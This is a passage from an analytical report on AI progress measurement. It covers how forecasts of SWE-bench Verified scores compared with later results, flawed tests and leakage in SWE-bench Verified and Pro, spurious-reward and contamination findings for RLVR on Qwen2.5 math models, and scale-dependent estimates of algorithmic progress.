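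For weak elicitation, they ran 17 models in a simple harness with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. For strong elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards, whose harnesses often included steps designed for this benchmark, such as retrying failed fixes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

One forecast predicted that by January 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 54% with a simple harness and 87% with strong elicitation. It also predicted that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

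### The scores actually reached

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives 80.9% as the best reported score in February 2026. The nearest check for simple harnesses is the bash-only leaderboard, on which SWE-bench's developers run every model in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score there that month, 76.8%, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models.

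| | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score by February 2026 | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple harness | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Strong elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |

The forecast for strong elicitation was within the typical error of the earlier tests, and its central prediction for reaching 90% was only about a month early. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed that mark in April 2026 with a score of 93.9%, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*.

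The forecast for simple harnesses was far too low. It predicted that scores would reach 90% in January 2028, but ten models had passed 90% in mini-SWE-agent by September 2026, according to the page *SWE-bench Verified* from the testing company Vals AI. Differences in testing could explain some of the error. Pimpale and colleagues limited each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, whereas GPT-5.2 averaged 2.09 million tokens per problem in Vals AI's runs.

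A likelier main cause is that most of the models behind the forecast predate reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers had named this as the main reason their forecast might be too low, and some of them already thought it was, according to Apollo Research's summary.

The forecast projected that the large gap between simple and elaborate harnesses would persist, at 33 points. By February 2026, the best scores with each type of harness were only about 4 points apart. Newer models evidently depended much less on the harness for this benchmark. Anyone who assumed that an elaborate harness would add 30 points to any model's score would have overestimated its effect on the newer ones.

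Harness quality still mattered, though. In February 2026, the research institute Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits and re-ran key models. Their scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's page for *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Errors in both directions

We can use the scores to check how close the forecast came, but not to judge how good the models were at fixing software. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen the problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. In February 2026, after an audit, OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

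The auditors looked at 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another, the tests cover three faults, only one of which is in the description.

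The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which the auditors chose because a strong model often failed them. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had predicted using an S-curve with an assumed ceiling of 100%.

The audit also found evidence of leakage, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django, a web framework. Django supplies 231 of the 500 problems, so knowledge of later versions, though ordinary for a working programmer, is unusually useful on this benchmark.

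OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to extract memorised material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the benchmark. It doesn't show how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. The 31 problems amount to 6 points, but some of those passes could have come from good guesses, and leaked fixes could also have helped on problems with fair tests.

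Estimates vary on how often the tests reject good work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written fixes that had failed the tests. The fixes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid fix for only one of them. Epoch AI had earlier put the benchmark's overall error rate at 5 to 10%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's reviewers checked whether the tests could reject a correct fix, while METR's judged whether particular rejected fixes were good. An unfair test lowers a model's score only when the model writes a correct fix and the test rejects it. METR's sample was also small and came from three projects, none of them Django. Still, if METR's result held across the benchmark, flawed tests would have lowered the scores of the models METR studied by only a few points.

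### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Later scores went well above the ceiling of about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's results for September 2026, so it failed only 15 of the 500 problems. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI's auditors considered seriously flawed, it still passed the other 67.

Leaked answers could explain this, but models may also have become better at guessing what the hidden tests require, perhaps from the conventions in the surrounding code. Some of the tests may have been fairer than the auditors thought. A model could also find the human fix in the project's later version history, if testers leave it in place. Epoch AI deletes that history for this reason, but Vals AI's description of its method doesn't mention doing so. A total score alone doesn't show which of these explanations are correct.

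The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic tried to measure the part due to memorisation, and a set of notes titled *SWE-bench* summarises the analysis. A Claude-based checker estimated the probability that a model had memorised each fix, using signs such as verbatim code and distinctive comments. The researchers then removed every problem flagged for any of the models. At their reference threshold, this removed 8 to 15% of problems and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was about 13 points, so most of it remained.

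This is the right comparison for judging a trend, but the checker looks for copied text. The Olmo 3 study found that filters based on wording miss most semantic duplicates, and a model could use a remembered solution without reproducing its wording. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Its analysis makes it unlikely that verbatim memorisation explains the improvement, but leakage that doesn't involve copied wording could still explain part of it.

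### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's auditors had found less leakage in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit found that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken.

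The auditors used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while software engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. An independent audit described in a comment on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

As before, many tests were too strict. The auditors also found tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Such tests raise scores even without leakage, and a search of the training data would not find them.

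The top score shows that a model can pass some broken tasks, so these tasks don't simply cap scores. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken ones. By the agents' count, at least 56 did. The score alone doesn't show how many of those passes reflect complete, correct work.

### How a correct forecast can leave ability unknown

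Two models with the same score could differ greatly in ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models each score 400 on a benchmark of 500 problems, and 82 of the problems have unfair tests, as OpenAI's audit suggests for SWE-bench Verified. Model A has seen no leaked answers. It solves 400 of the 418 fair problems and writes correct fixes for 78 of the unfair ones, but the tests reject all 78. Model B solves 300 of the fair problems by itself. It passes another 70 fair problems and 30 unfair ones because it remembers the original fixes. It could have fixed 45 of the 82 unfair problems without leaked answers if the tests had been fair.

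| | Passes without leaked answers | Passes from leaked answers | Score | Correct fixes under fair conditions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 400 | 0 | 80% | 478 of 500 (96%) |
| Model B | 300 | 100 | 80% | 345 of 500 (69%) |

A forecaster who predicted 80% would be right about both models. In the terms of Esposito and Zhang's formula, flawed tests and leakage are biases with opposite signs that can cancel in the score. But Model A would do much better than Model B on new problems with fair tests, where neither bias would be present.

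The accuracy of the Apollo forecast is therefore weak evidence about programming ability. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curve to scores that already contained both kinds of error and checked it against more scores from the same benchmark. The forecast could succeed if ability improved as expected, or if ability improved more slowly while leakage increased.

The uncertainty grows as scores approach the top of the scale. The LessWrong commenter who quoted Mythos Preview's 93.9% converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons at a 50% success rate. The horizon was 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter added that unless the benchmark's real ceiling is known, these horizons "could really be anything".

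Even a benchmark without leakage or unfair tests would measure something narrower than useful programming. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who had written each one. The five models that wrote the fixes were released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and are well behind today's best. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had actually merged. After adjusting for this, METR found that their acceptance rate for the AI-written fixes was about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

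METR leaves open the possibility that the models could write acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, with no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would, and better prompting might have fixed many of the complaints about style. The result is clear evidence that forecasters get the level wrong if they read the score as the share of fixes a project would accept. The evidence that they also get the rate of improvement wrong is much weaker. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

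## Reward training on Qwen2.5 mathematics models: new ability, old ability or leaked answers

In 2025, many researchers reported large gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Much of this work used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024 that is now far behind the leading systems. The same benchmark score would rise whether the training taught the models new mathematics, made them use ability they already had, or helped them recall leaked answers.

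RLVR needs problems whose answers a program can check. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often eight or more.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

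GRPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, turns each reward rᵢ into an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

Researchers had reasons to credit RLVR with new ability. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 owed much of their success in mathematics to it, and reinforcement learning had earlier produced Go programs that found their own strategies. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a wide belief that RLVR would likewise take language models beyond what their base models could do. In the paper's own experiments, RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, from 34.5% to 74.4%, which seemed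 to support that belief.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra mathematical pre-training, under five reward rules, keeping the rest of the training the same. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| An attempt earns a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---:|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
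| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts its answer in a box, as instructed | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, so the Qwen2.5 model can't have learned any from them. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

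Random rewards change the model in a consistent direction even though their advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the probability of each token. Under random rewards, clipping on average raises token probabilities that have fallen below the permitted range and lowers those that have risen above it.

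With a limit of 20% either way, a token with a probability of 85% would have to reach 102% to go above the range, which is impossible. It can therefore receive the upward push but never the downward one, so the model writes what it already favors even more often. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain.

One such habit is writing Python code as part of a solution, although the model cannot run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain, so other habits probably changed too.

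The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers but did better without it. Training improved its score mostly by getting it to use code less often.

### How much a better prompt achieves

If training only changes a model's habits, a prompt might have the same effect. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% with no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post on the same research, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reward training should at least beat better prompting before it counts as improving reasoning.

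In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without its official chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking. The model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. Many of the reported gains from reward training look much smaller when measured against the score without the template.

After training, Shao and colleagues' models scored 78.5% with correct rewards and 70.8% with random ones. Measured from the higher starting score, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29 points to about 6, and the gain from random rewards disappears. These figures are approximate because they combine two research groups' tests, but they show how much of the gain credited to training depended on a weak measurement of the starting score.

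### Completing test problems from a fragment

The prompt results look like elicitation, but a better prompt could also help a model recall leaked answers. To look for leakage, Wu and colleagues gave models the first part of a test problem and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

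The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen's results fall to zero on the two tests that came out after the model, which is strong evidence that its training data contained many of the older problems. The model also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text, so it had probably seen solutions as well. The later Qwen3 base models show the same signs, with Qwen3-14B-Base completing 43.6% of MATH-500 problems.

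Leakage on this scale makes MATH-500 a poor test of what Qwen models can do. But it doesn't show why their scores rose during training, because a model that has seen a problem may also be able to solve it without remembering the answer.

### Separating leakage from elicitation

An experiment can distinguish between explanations that predict different results. Testing on new problems can distinguish elicitation from leakage, but testing a better prompt on old problems can't.

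| Source of the gain | Untrained model, better prompt, old problems | Trained model, new problems | Untrained model, many attempts at new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited ability | Score rises | Score rises | Often succeeds |
| Leaked answers | Score can rise | No rise | Fails |
| New ability | Little change | Score rises | Fails |

Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from random numbers. No model could have seen these expressions before. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems.

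Exact answers to these problems are long decimals, which the model would almost never get completely right. The researchers instead gave partial credit for closeness:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.4 when the correct one is 100 earns about 0.80.

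With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and outscored the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains that faded on the ten-step problems, and performance collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main reason random rewards had worked on MATH-500.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the new problems differed from the old ones in type as well as age. The researchers' own explanation is that clipping strengthens tokens the model is already confident about, and that Qwen was much less confident on ten-step arithmetic. Leakage can make a model confident, but so can an easy problem or a familiar style of solution, so random rewards might have failed on long arithmetic even if MATH-500 had never leaked.

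The AIME competition allows a closer comparison because its problems are similar in kind from year to year. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, correct rewards clearly did better than the other reward rules, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This supports the leakage explanation, but each year has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

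Some evidence also points to elicitation on new problems. Removing the chat template raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score over 16 attempts on LiveMathBench from 5.8% to 9.5%, and leaked answers are unlikely to explain that gain. Elicitation and leaked answers probably both contributed to the MATH-500 gains, but these experiments can't show how much of the 21-point gain from random rewards came from each.

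*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the models' internals and identifies layers that appear to switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. For its tests, however, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of what is in dispute, because drawing out an ability the model already had would produce the same change.

Shao and colleagues have become more cautious. In June 2025 they described random rewards as eliciting strong mathematical reasoning. They repeat this in the abstract of their February 2026 revision, but add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

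### Comparing models over many attempts

Yue and colleagues asked whether correct rewards teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't solve. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the single-attempt rate to 60% barely changes that chance, though the model seems to have gained a new ability when it is tested on a single attempt.

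In practice, p is unknown. Researchers take n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from those n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, with 5 correct attempts out of 256, pass@16 is about 28%.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores in percent as training continued. Omni-MATH is a set of harder competition problems, and its scores come from 821 problems that the researchers kept out of training.

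| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score on Omni-MATH, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by 5 percentage points. On AIME 2024, an RLVR-trained model could solve 19 problems, all of which were among the 23 its base model could solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems the base model rarely solves. Training can lock the model into a wrong approach before it happens to try the right one.

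Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR made the models more reliable without giving them new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. This fits Wang and Heckel's results for such models.

Leaked answers can also inflate many-attempt scores. If the base model recalls a leaked answer once in 256 attempts, that counts as existing ability, so the MATH-500 figures are weak evidence about reasoning. The overall pattern doesn't depend on MATH-500, though, since the researchers also found it with Llama 3.1 8B and on recent programming problems.

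The base model could also have reached some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, though the AIME sample is tiny.

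*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which evaluates the reasoning as well as the answer. It argues that RLVR promotes correct reasoning on this measure, an improvement that ordinary pass@k can hide.

### What old ability means for a forecast

If RLVR only makes existing ability more reliable, its gains should stop when the single-attempt score reaches the base model's many-attempt score. On Omni-MATH, that limit would be about 41 points above the single-attempt score after 450 steps, and a stronger base model would raise the limit. A forecaster who accepts the elicitation explanation therefore shouldn't conclude that progress from RLVR is nearly over.

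The practical value of the overhang depends on whether someone can recognise a correct attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes, but a student who hasn't solved a mathematics problem usually can't tell which of 256 answers is right. Raising the success rate from 2% to 60% therefore helps the student a lot, even if the ability isn't new.

### Evidence for ability beyond the base model

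Later work challenges the idea that RLVR can't go beyond the base model. *ProRL* (2025) reports new ability after longer training. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers who make this challenge argue that models can discover new solutions given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. In Yue and colleagues' table, pass@256 scores fell as training continued, so more steps alone aren't enough.

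A falling total can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RLVR, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems.

This is direct evidence against the claim that RLVR never adds anything, but 256 failures don't prove that the untrained model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts has a 28% chance of failing all 256. The untrained model could therefore solve some of the problems that seem newly solvable if it were tested again.

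The distinction between old and new ability may be too sharp. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 7,500 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 97%, the model will solve the problem about 30% of the time.

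The model could already do every step, but it can now solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed in 256 attempts. This may have happened in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where Qwen did better after training with correct rewards than in the best of its earlier attempts.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model learns nothing from a hard problem if every attempt fails, because all the rewards are then equal and all the advantages are zero. With eight attempts, this happens 85% of the time if each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and almost always if the chance is 0.01%.

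Their remedy is to show the model a teacher's solutions to a few problems near its limit and then continue with RLVR. They repeat this for three rounds, choosing 20 problems each time. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8.

That gain shouldn't be credited entirely to the rewards, because the teacher also supplied information. Some of the gain may also be ability the model already had. *Bits That Count* found that elicitation can need only one example, so 60 worked solutions might draw out ability that didn't show up in 256 unaided attempts. Pass@256 is a useful estimate of what a base model can do, but it isn't an upper limit.

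### Applying the results to frontier models

These results are weak evidence about the training of today's leading models. Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and they left open whether much more training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. They suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning. Shao and colleagues limited their original claim about latent ability to the amounts of compute typical of open-source work.

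Frontier developers can afford to train for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and researchers who think reward training can create new ability expect it to do so under those conditions. A forecaster therefore can't use the Qwen results to work out how much of a frontier model's improvement came from elicitation. To find out, a developer would have to test the model on new problems before and after reward training, with good prompts and many attempts both times.

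## Estimates of algorithmic progress that depend on scale

Researchers can count the operations in a training run but can't directly measure how good its methods were, so they credit better methods with whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Suppose a new model used 100 times as much compute as an old one, but performs as well as the old one would have with 1,000 times as much. The remaining factor of 10 is the estimate of algorithmic progress. Economists estimate productivity growth in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

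The remainder includes anything else that changed over the same years, such as how much models had practiced with test formats, a difference that equal fine-tuning revealed on MMLU. Researchers who use this method also usually assume that a better technique saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

### Estimates of yearly progress

The usual baseline comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula to about 230 models' errors in predicting ordinary text:

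L = A · e^(−at) / N^α + B · e^(−bt) / D^β

- L is the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error.
- N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data.
- t is the publication date in years.
- a and b are the yearly effects of better methods.
- A, B, α and β are constants.

With a and b above zero, loss falls every year even if N and D stay the same, and that fall is the residual. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

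If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods over that period would be equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed a gain that large anywhere in their data, and that recent innovations might do little for very small models.

Later estimates are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimates progress at about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x, where 1x means methods aren't improving at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes estimates of 3.5x and 10x a year for all stages of development. The estimates differ partly because the earlier figure of 2.7x covers only pre-training.

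### Removing innovations one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests which innovations produced the 22,000x gain. The figures below come from its 2026 revision. The researchers started with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

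No single component saved as much as half the compute. The largest efficiency gain, 1.87x, came from moving the step that normalizes the network's internal signals. A newer optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) gave 1.67x, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44x. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

The researchers also compared the complete modern model with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the gains from individual components predicted an overall efficiency gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. The researchers suspect that components work best with others of their own generation. Replacing a modern component with an older one would then create a mismatch as well as remove the modern component's benefit, so the test would overstate how much that component contributed.

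The size of this effect is uncertain. When the researchers reverted four components together, the saving was 1.33x on fitted curves and 2.7x on individual training runs, compared with a predicted 3.55x.

Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) bring the total to about 76x, nearly 300 times less than 22,000x.

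### Gains that grow with compute

The proposed explanation for the gap is that some innovations save much more compute in large training runs. To test this, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design that replaced them, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. They fitted each family's results to a curve:

L − 1.9 = k · C^(−α)

C is training compute, k is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra compute helped the Transformer more.

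Lowering the avoidable loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 100 times more compute for the LSTM but about 27 times more for the Transformer, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows from 7.9x to 29x. A Transformer with the older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089, which suggests that the newer components helped about equally at every scale tested.

A second gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. Rules published in 2020 recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. The "Chinchilla" rules of 2022 recommended dividing it about evenly, and the penalty for following the old rules is larger in very large runs. The researchers calculated this gain from published formulas and don't know which rules each developer followed.

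Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2023 gives the following breakdown. The factors multiply, so the shares are in logarithms.

| Source | Compute saving at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rules | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

At 10¹⁶ operations, around the start of the experimental range, the total could be only about 20x.

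The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows over the range tested. The 3,360x estimate is much less certain, because 2023 training runs used about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while holding the fitted results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might reduce the Transformer's advantage. Under all these variations, the two scale-dependent gains still account for most of the total.

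### The choice of reference model

If an innovation's value grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the older model chosen for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers.

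Both rates describe the same models, whose design never changes. The advantage over LSTMs grows only because the training runs get larger. A forecaster who sees 63% a year would be wrong to expect next year's methods to save that much compute relative to this year's.

### Compute's share among 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied the residual method to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models, which contributed to the faster progress since 2024. Their regression predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, in log-odds and adjusted for guessing:

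log-odds of score = constant + β · log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The estimate of β is 0.789, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. The effect of the last period relative to the first is 0.692, which represents methods that spread across the whole field. Dividing it by β converts it into compute:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared methods therefore gave a gain equivalent to 7.5 times more compute. But the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which began in October 2023 and has an effect of 0.702, so extrapolating 7.5x as a steady rate would be risky. Training on the test task also spread at about that time and may explain part of the gain.

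Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. This is a share of the score itself, but for a forecast it is more useful to break down the increase in the score, which here is from an adjusted 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5.

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---:|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
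| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the entire increase, because GPT-4.5's estimated training compute is about 5,000 times Llama 2 70B's. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the estimate comes from an outside source. If it were ten times too high, compute's contribution would fall to about 2.1 and the unexplained −1.3 would shrink to about −0.5. When the researchers removed all models with compute estimates from that source, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and compute contributed 1.5, still about twice as much as shared methods.

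The 80 to 90% figure applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained. Methods also mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell about 50-fold.

The regression estimates a single saving for all scales. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the saving varied with scale by letting β differ between periods. β was higher in later periods, as it would be if new methods helped large models more, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

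The separate regressions for major developers suggest more strongly that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Applying the same conversion to those coefficients gives a shared gain of about 1.7x among the 61 models with less compute and about 51x among the 61 with more. These samples are small, and errors in the compute estimates could inflate the larger figure by making compute look less useful than it was.

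### Separating compute from what rose with it

A developer that spends ten times more on a training run probably also spends more on data, testing and engineers. The regression has no variables for these, so β can include their benefits.

Suppose tenfold more compute by itself adds 0.6 to the log-odds, and the accompanying improvements add another 0.189. The regression would still give 0.789 for compute. Compute's contribution to GPT-4.5's lead over Llama 2 70B would then be 2.2 instead of 2.9. If the period effect stayed the same, shared methods would be worth a 14-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold increase.

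A forecaster could still use 0.789 to predict a larger run, provided the accompanying improvements continue. The forecast would be wrong if a developer added chips without those improvements, or improved its data and testing on a fixed compute budget. Adding more models to the regression wouldn't solve the problem while compute and the other improvements keep rising together.

The correlation can also bias estimates of algorithmic progress upwards. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for it might reduce such estimates by about a factor of ten.

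Experiments can break the correlation between new methods and greater compute by training old and new methods with the same compute and data at several scales. The Transformer's extra advantage in large runs still depends on both the method and the compute, like the joint gain from model and harness discussed earlier, so a forecaster needs to know the effect of changing only the methods or only the compute.

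### Two formulas that fit the same history

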